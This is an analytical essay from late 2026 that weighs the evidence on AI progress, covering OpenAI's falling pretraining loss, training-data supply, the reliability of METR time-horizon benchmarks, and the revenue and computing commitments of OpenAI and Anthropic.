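On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. Outsiders had never had such a series of measurements for a leading company. OpenAI had tested all 13 models on the same set of its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains how to calculate loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). For each token in a text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next, then averages the results. Raising e to the negative of the loss converts it back into a typical probability for the right token, so a loss of 0.99 corresponds to e^(−0.99), or 37%.

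| Model or range in OpenAI's series | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the models' losses, leaving out one model that OpenAI has not released. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. However, the second line covers well under a year, and choosing a break after seeing the data tends to produce a sharp one.

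OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. In a footnote to his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki credits automated research with a smaller share, but adds that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. He knows far more than outsiders about how OpenAI trained them, but he gives no figures to support this breakdown.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from public information and criticises METR for omitting this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary human research it had saved up and then used computing capacity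 that had grown in the meantime. The commenter offers this as a baseline that other explanations must improve on, not as an established fact.

If the recent fall was mainly catching up, the long-run average is a better guide to the future than either of METR's lines. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 by November 2026, an average of 0.04 a year, and the rate should return towards that figure once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If instead AI systems now do enough of the research to keep pretraining improving faster, the rate should stay well above it. Nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

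There are also doubts about the measurement, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). One is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cut the same file into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens and the model predicts its contents as well as before, the average loss rises to 0.947. That increase would cancel about two years of progress at METR's slower rate.

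The tokenizer change could therefore have made 2023 to 2025 look flatter than they were and inflated the sevenfold contrast. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again. Companies could avoid the problem by measuring loss per character instead of per token.

Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test code. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unlucky choice of files is unlikely to have produced a decline across many models. But one company's code is a narrow sample of what people write. A developer can also lower its loss on code by adding more code to the training mix, without necessarily improving the model at anything else. Pachocki accepts that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Toby Ord, the philosopher who criticised the returns to scaling, worries that the shape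 of the whole curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now the company's chief science officer. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so the decline is not unique to OpenAI's code. The levels are hard to compare because the two companies train on different mixtures of text and test on different data.

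OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would separate the causes much better. With the Kaplan group's exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes (0.91/0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times, the effective compute. That exponent came from other text and doesn't account for the floor below which loss can't fall, so 37 is only an illustration. OpenAI could have achieved the same reduction with 37 times the training compute, with methods 37 times as efficient, or with about a sixfold increase in both.

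### What improved while pretraining stood still

According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, differed little in loss. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro scored 29 points above GPT-4 on the ECI. So better prediction of text can't account for most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

Reinforcement learning and reasoning are the most likely explanation. Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and step-by-step reasoning does not lower it either. The timing also fits. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, apparently because of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in the ECI trend to April 2024 and found a 40% acceleration in the time horizon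 in October 2024.

GPT-4.5 is an exception to the flat years and helps explain them. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, so by February 2025 OpenAI already knew how to build a much better text predictor. OpenAI achieved this by making GPT-4.5 very large, but customers were unimpressed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

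OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5. Had it continued the earlier pattern of roughly a hundredfold increase for each main GPT model, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If half of them had each done 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would have taken

10²⁷ / (250,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

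One run would have used half of OpenAI's chips for nearly four months, leaving only the other half for serving customers and running experiments. You called committing so much to one run "pretty irresponsible". Reasoning training offered similar-sized gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

Compute still mattered to OpenAI, which chose a more efficient method partly because it was short of chips. xAI used more training compute for Grok 4 than any other developer had used, but Transformer reports that observers did not find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. The comparison suggests that good methods made up for at least a severalfold difference in compute in the summer of 2025.

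The savings from reasoning training were also partly temporary. A developer that has spent very little on a new technique can increase its spending a hundredfold without needing many chips, but only once or twice before the technique costs as much as pretraining. The two costs were becoming comparable by late 2025, and Epoch AI's researchers thought post-training compute could keep growing at its existing rate for little more than a year. Former OpenAI research chief Bob McGrew expected large pretraining runs to become attractive again then. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 suggests he was right.

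The ECI rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, close to its trend since 2024, even though the fall in loss sped up sevenfold. OpenAI may have used better pretraining to replace gains that had become more expensive to get from reinforcement learning. Or the index may miss some of what the new base models can do. In either case, the causes of progress can change a lot while the capability trend stays smooth.

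Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years on certain tasks. METR estimated that the growing use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation based on when each company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If both companies sped up once and by about the same factor, Anthropic may just have adopted the method later.

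Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the assistants were too weak to help much with research. The simpler explanation is therefore attractive for Anthropic too. But the data are sparse, and coding assistants became much better at about the time Anthropic's progress sped up, so both causes may have contributed.

### Whether developers will run out of data

Developers can buy more chips, but the stock of published human text is limited. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that language models would probably use up high-quality text before 2026. They revised the forecast in 2024, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be good training material. They then estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to exhaust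 it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives similar dates. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. If the largest datasets grow 2.5-fold a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion after

log 20 / log 2.5 ≈ 3.3 years,

in the middle of 2027. With the low estimate of the stock they would have reached the limit in mid-2026, and with the high one they will reach it in late 2028. A tenfold error in the size of the stock shifts the date by only two and a half years, because the datasets grow so quickly.

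Industry opinion about training data changed faster than the supply did. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "the data situation is still quite good". In December 2024, after leaving the company, he told a conference that the industry had reached peak data and that pretraining as people knew it would end.

So far the shortage has not had the effect he predicted. The original forecast expected good text to run out by 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster that year than in the three years before. One reason is that a model can learn from the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a dataset were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text, though further passes helped less and less. OpenAI has not said how much text it uses, and its test covers only code,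 so its figures can't show whether other kinds of text have become a constraint.

Developers also improve the text they train on. AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose argument Ho discusses for Epoch AI, thinks better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the later model's methods a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain a gain that large. Their training data changed far more, from lightly filtered web pages to material that developers had selected, rewritten or generated for particular skills. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025. Ho agrees that data matters a great deal but is not sure that it explains all of the remaining gain, since some studies tried to exclude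 models trained on other models' outputs and still found very fast gains.

Synthetic data, which is data generated by a model, lets a developer turn compute into training material. For code, a model can write many solutions to a problem, and a program can discard those that fail its tests. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and a fifth of them are in solutions that pass. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so producing the trillion usable tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. Even if the true figure were many times higher, a rich developer could supply the compute.

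Training on synthetic data risks passing one model's weaknesses on to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each generation of models is trained only on the previous generation's output, rare words and unusual cases gradually disappear. Later experiments largely prevented this by keeping the original human text in the training data. Synthetic data can therefore add considerably to the supply of human text, but the results do not support replacing human text altogether.

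Reinforcement learning requires a different kind of data, which comes from training environments. These are simulated workplaces or sets of problems in which a model can act and a program or person can grade the result. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. A model can make an unlimited number of attempts in one environment, but it may learn very little from each, because a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took 50,000 tokens. If the model fails every time or succeeds every time, the grades don't help it improve, so developers must keep finding harder tasks as their models get better.

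Some tasks can't be graded automatically. Judging a legal argument or a business plan usually takes an expert, and the result may not be clear for years. In these fields, a developer with unlimited chips would still have to wait for people to write the tasks and grade the answers.

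## Whether capability scores reflect useful ability

Tasks that a program can grade are the easiest to train models on and to turn into tests. If models improve mainly at these tasks, their scores can climb steadily while customers gain much less. Scores could then rise smoothly during an investment bubble, because companies pay for finished work and a higher score does not guarantee more of it.

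People who disagree about AI's future often disagree about which evidence to watch. The commentator Richard Hanania sees AI as a normal technology and prefers market indicators. One of his critics points instead to rapid growth in measures such as the ECI and METR's time horizons. METR's chart is the best known of these measures. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it with Moore's law and suggests that people who say the chart is holding up the global stock market may be exaggerating only slightly.

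### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people, gives skilled people a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model try the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

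*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model may finish the task much sooner.

In December 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.585. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks that take a person about seven minutes.

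*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR later added Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
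| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. The horizon would grow 17-fold in a year if it doubled every 89 days, eightfold if it doubled every four months, and less than fourfold if it doubled every 196 days.

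A tenfold increase on this scale represents more progress at some points than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement, whereas rising from 30 minutes to five hours required much more. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell mostly within the easier range and took 21 months, while the 18-fold rise from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 took only 14 months. Fithian's correction therefore makes the recent acceleration look larger.

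### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. Its estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Depending on where in that interval the true value lies, the doubling time since o1 could be anywhere from about two months to nearly five.

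Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take a person 16 hours, those ten decide the result, and *β* is the same as for Opus 4.5. A model that completes five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. Completing six gives a horizon of 32 hours and completing seven gives 68, so one lucky success can double the measured horizon.

In January, METR raised the number of its tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The new set of tasks raised Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 minutes to 320, though the model had not changed. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the best models were already close to exhausting the larger set. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

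On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some of these abilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

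METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed (with a range of 1.3 to three times) has a similar limit. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it covers only the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do on real research work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI agents. OpenAI's figures cover successive months of 2026, while Google's cover a single period.

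Naam found that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents can complete with an 80% success rate, was about nine minutes of human work for agents at Google and 16 minutes for those at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly six hours and nine hours. The figure from the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

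Some gap between benchmark scores and useful ability is not surprising, because benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites METR's own list of the differences. A program can score every METR task, no task involves other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. At work, people often have to find out what the task is before they can start. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. He also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

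OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Both the task lengths and the success rates are OpenAI's estimates. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, and the November figures suggest that such an intern would fail most of its day-long assignments.

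### How the threshold changes the gap

Naam's conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. METR's formula gives a rough estimate of how much, if each of OpenAI's two ranges is treated as a single length near its middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2× |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7× |
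| 50% horizon from the formula | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon from the formula | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's four, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they come from extending a curve drawn through two points to much shorter tasks, and they match Naam's adjusted 16 minutes partly by luck. They are still consistent with his claim that reliability improved slowly. But at the 50% threshold, the same data could support the argument that the benchmark trend is fairly accurate.

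The 80% horizon may lag because some failures depend little on the task's length. If 15% of requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks, agents must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% fail for such reasons, agents must complete all the others, however short the tasks are. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove these failures, but nobody can be sure how many there are.

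The threshold that matters to a customer depends on how hard the work is to check. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking takes 15 minutes and the person redoes the failures, the average time falls to two and a quarter hours. If checking takes two hours, the agent saves no time. Software with good automatic tests is closer to the first case. Research code can be closer to the second. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

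### Whether the tasks are comparable

METR's times come from people who are generally skilled but new to the task. METR has said that an expert who works on the same code every day might need only a tenth of the time. A tenfold correction would reduce Naam's gaps to between threefold and fourfold. His benchmark figures are also estimates. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and he estimated the horizons of later models from their ECI scores.

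OpenAI's overall rate also combines very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run models for users. Suppose researchers first give agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, and the agents succeed at 52% overall. If the researchers come to trust the agents and make four-fifths of the requests coding tasks, the rate falls to 36% even though the agents haven't changed.

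OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as models improved, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The published trend understates the improvement if staff gave better models harder work, and overstates it if they learned which requests fail and stopped making them. OpenAI could settle this by running old and new models on a fixed sample of past requests, but that sample would itself be a benchmark, with some of the same weaknesses as other benchmarks.

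These replies narrow Naam's gap but don't close it. Even the 50% horizon of about two hours is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. A company that plans to replace staff because an AI model has a 16-hour horizon will probably find that the model can do less than it expected.

### How the setup of a test changes the score

A model's score can depend greatly on its harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests models on small interactive games whose rules they must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed.

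Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it ran with software built to suit it, with no change to the model itself. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other developers' models, since it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher figure is a fair measure of how well the model does with that software. Customers usually buy the model and its software together, so they may care more about the higher figure, provided that the same software also helps with their own work.

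A chart that mixed the two kinds of score could show a large gain in capability when only the setup had changed. A model may also look weak on an old test because the software around it prevents it from keeping notes, then score much higher once a developer fixes that.

### Evidence from software and from users

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that, in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 times the activity for 1.3 times the releases).

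The extra code may still have been good, because a team must also decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release and AI made only that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%. Further speedups in writing code would help less and less, and even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% in total. The flat downloads are harder to explain. People may need time to find new software, but it may also be that few people wanted the extra releases.

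Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a similar mismatch when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. He wrote in *AI #195* that it matched Claude Fable on the ECI, where Fable 5.2 had just set the record, but that early user feedback was unpromising. Two weeks later, in *AI #197*, he judged that the model was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work, even though Bogaart and colleagues had estimated a 72% chance that the older GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Opus 5.5. One experienced user's preference is weak evidence, but it concerns things that short tests often miss, such as whether a model does what the user meant.

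In answer to separate questions, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers are hypothetical and come from people who build the product. The median researcher also used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, but OpenAI doesn't pay those prices for its own models.

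### The mathematical results of late 2026

The most striking evidence of ability comes from open problems in mathematics. These have no published answers for a model to memorise, and a developer can't get a model to solve them by tuning it to old questions. Some of the new results also come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

| Result | Source of the claim | State of verification |
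|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers | Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge | A Lean proof, which Anthropic has cut from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 |
| VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that some algebraic formulas are much harder to compute than others | Anthropic | A claim by the company until specialists confirm it |
| 722 manuscripts, including a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture | OpenAI, from an unreleased model | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors |

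The first two results come from Mowshowitz's newsletter on the last weeks of November, and OpenAI announced the manuscripts in October. A Lean proof greatly reduces the room for error, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. They can do this without reading all 76,000 lines, because the statement and its definitions are a small part of the whole. The shorter proof mainly helps people who want to understand why the result is true.

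The AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？* in September that the mathematical results of that summer looked less original after experts had examined them. Their article came before the claims about the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, so it can't settle them. But it gives a good reason to ask how much of each new proof was already in the literature and how much the human collaborators contributed.

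Even a correct proof of a famous conjecture is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an insurance claim. Companies also announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the ones the models fail to solve. Mathematical ability can still have practical effects. In early December, American security agencies and eight companies, including Apple and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. Mowshowitz connected the news with AI but was waiting for clearer details.

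### Which measures are hardest to inflate

A measure is easy to inflate when the person who benefits from a high figure also chooses the task, the setup or the judge. The AI researcher Eli Tyre asked Fable to estimate how long his recent software would have taken to build without AI. Its estimate was 7,000 hours or more, at least a hundred times the 70 hours he had spent at the screen. The estimate may be right, but nobody built the software without AI, so there is nothing to compare it with. Public benchmarks are better because all models are tested on the same questions, although developers can train their models on similar ones.

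METR's expenditure horizon is a more demanding measure: the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement, including the cost of computing and failed ideas. The Decoder describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Six AI models started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while human contributors had spent around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

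Such a result is hard to fake because anyone can rerun the training program and time it. But it covers one narrow task, and the models in the trial date from July 2026 or earlier. Formal proofs of old conjectures are also hard to fake, and similarly narrow.

Measures of demand cover a much wider range of work than capability tests do. A download takes a user a little time and a purchase costs money, and a developer can't increase downloads or purchases by changing a test. Purchases can still mislead when a supplier has funded the customer, or when companies are trying AI out and will cancel if it doesn't help. Renewals at full price by customers who rely on their own income are therefore better evidence of usefulness than first purchases.

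## Whether revenue can pay for the computing power

Customers now spend heavily on AI, but the companies that sell it have committed to spend far more on computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic nearly covered its operating costs, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's figures come from the S-1 registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares began trading in November. A company that misleads investors in an S-1 can face lawsuits and penalties. OpenAI is still private, and its 2026 figures come mostly from journalists who saw investor documents or talked to people who knew the numbers.

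| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | about $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue, first nine months | about $22 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $10.9 billion, before pay in shares | $0.6 billion |
| Computing commitments | about $750 billion | $895 billion |
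| Money in hand, end of September | more than $130 billion | about $132 billion |

OpenAI's third-quarter results are from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Its second-quarter revenue is from Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The first-quarter figure is calculated from the 18% growth rate in The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses*.

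The two operating losses are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's excludes pay in shares. That came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. In 2025 it lost $1.60, based on the audited accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which put revenue at $13.07 billion and the operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI's losses are therefore shrinking relative to its revenue but still growing in dollars.

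OpenAI is also losing money much faster than it forecast. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI projects sales of $100 billion by 2028* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told investors in 2024 to expect total losses of $44 billion through 2029, the year he forecast a first profit. OpenAI's operating losses for 2025 and for the second and third quarters of 2026 already add up to about $42 billion, although Altman may have been using a different measure of loss.

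Anthropic's $567 million loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching donations, which used no cash. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes such items, was $2.5 billion, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Nearly all of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from loans and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, these become worth more to their holders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

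The cost of computing per dollar of revenue is easier to interpret. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, or $1.59 for each dollar of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss*. The cost fell to 55 cents in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It rose to 58 cents in the third quarter because Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. These figures cover training as well as serving customers, so at least one leading developer has shown that sales can grow faster than computing costs.

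### Why OpenAI had both $70 billion and $50 billion of annual revenue

In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. In December, the Wall Street Journal put its annualised revenue at $50 billion, in a report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The gap between the two figures does not reflect a $20 billion loss of business.

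Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributes the $20 billion gap to how sales through partners are counted. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Some investors wanted to compare the two companies directly, so OpenAI's figure was "grossed up" to match Anthropic's method. Both methods comply with American accounting rules.

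Exame's *Receita da OpenAI se aproxima de US$ 50 bilhões, diz Financial Times* (2026) reports more of the arithmetic from the Financial Times. After investors' adjustment, OpenAI's revenue figure was $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told investors that it had grown by more than 70%. A 70% increase on $40 billion gives $68 billion, the figure that the television network CNBC reported.

The gap is still hard to check because OpenAI has not published how much its partners sold or what share of those sales it recorded. If OpenAI recorded $20 of every $100 that partners sold, then $25 billion of partner sales would account for a $20 billion difference. If partners kept 16%, as Anthropic's do, and OpenAI recorded the other $84, partner sales would have to be $125 billion, far more than OpenAI's whole business. The $50 billion figure is better supported, because Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial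 officer, gave almost the same number for the end of September in an interview.

Adjusting Anthropic's figure downwards is easier. About half of its 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, which kept about 16% of that half. If both shares were the same in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, from $17.0 billion to $15.6 billion. That would still be over 50% more than OpenAI's revenue.

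Even the $50 billion is a run rate, which OpenAI calculates by adding active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. It was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. If it stays flat through December, OpenAI will book about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Quarterly revenue can therefore keep rising for a while after the run rate levels off. Revenue for all of 2026 would be about $35 billion, half the figure that circulated in September.

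The November figure comes from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Two flat months may also mean little, because the Journal blames them largely on the weak launch of GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's sales had surged after the previous launch.

### When the commitments fall due

Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in about $68 billion of revenue in a year, slightly less than the commitments due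 in the first year.

After that first year, about $378 billion falls due over the next three and a quarter years, or $116 billion a year. If computing continues to cost 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times its current rate. Its revenue rose roughly twelvefold over the past year, so tripling it seems plausible. But the commitments are a minimum. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) describes plans to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips, which the total excludes because the deal has no fixed dollar amount.

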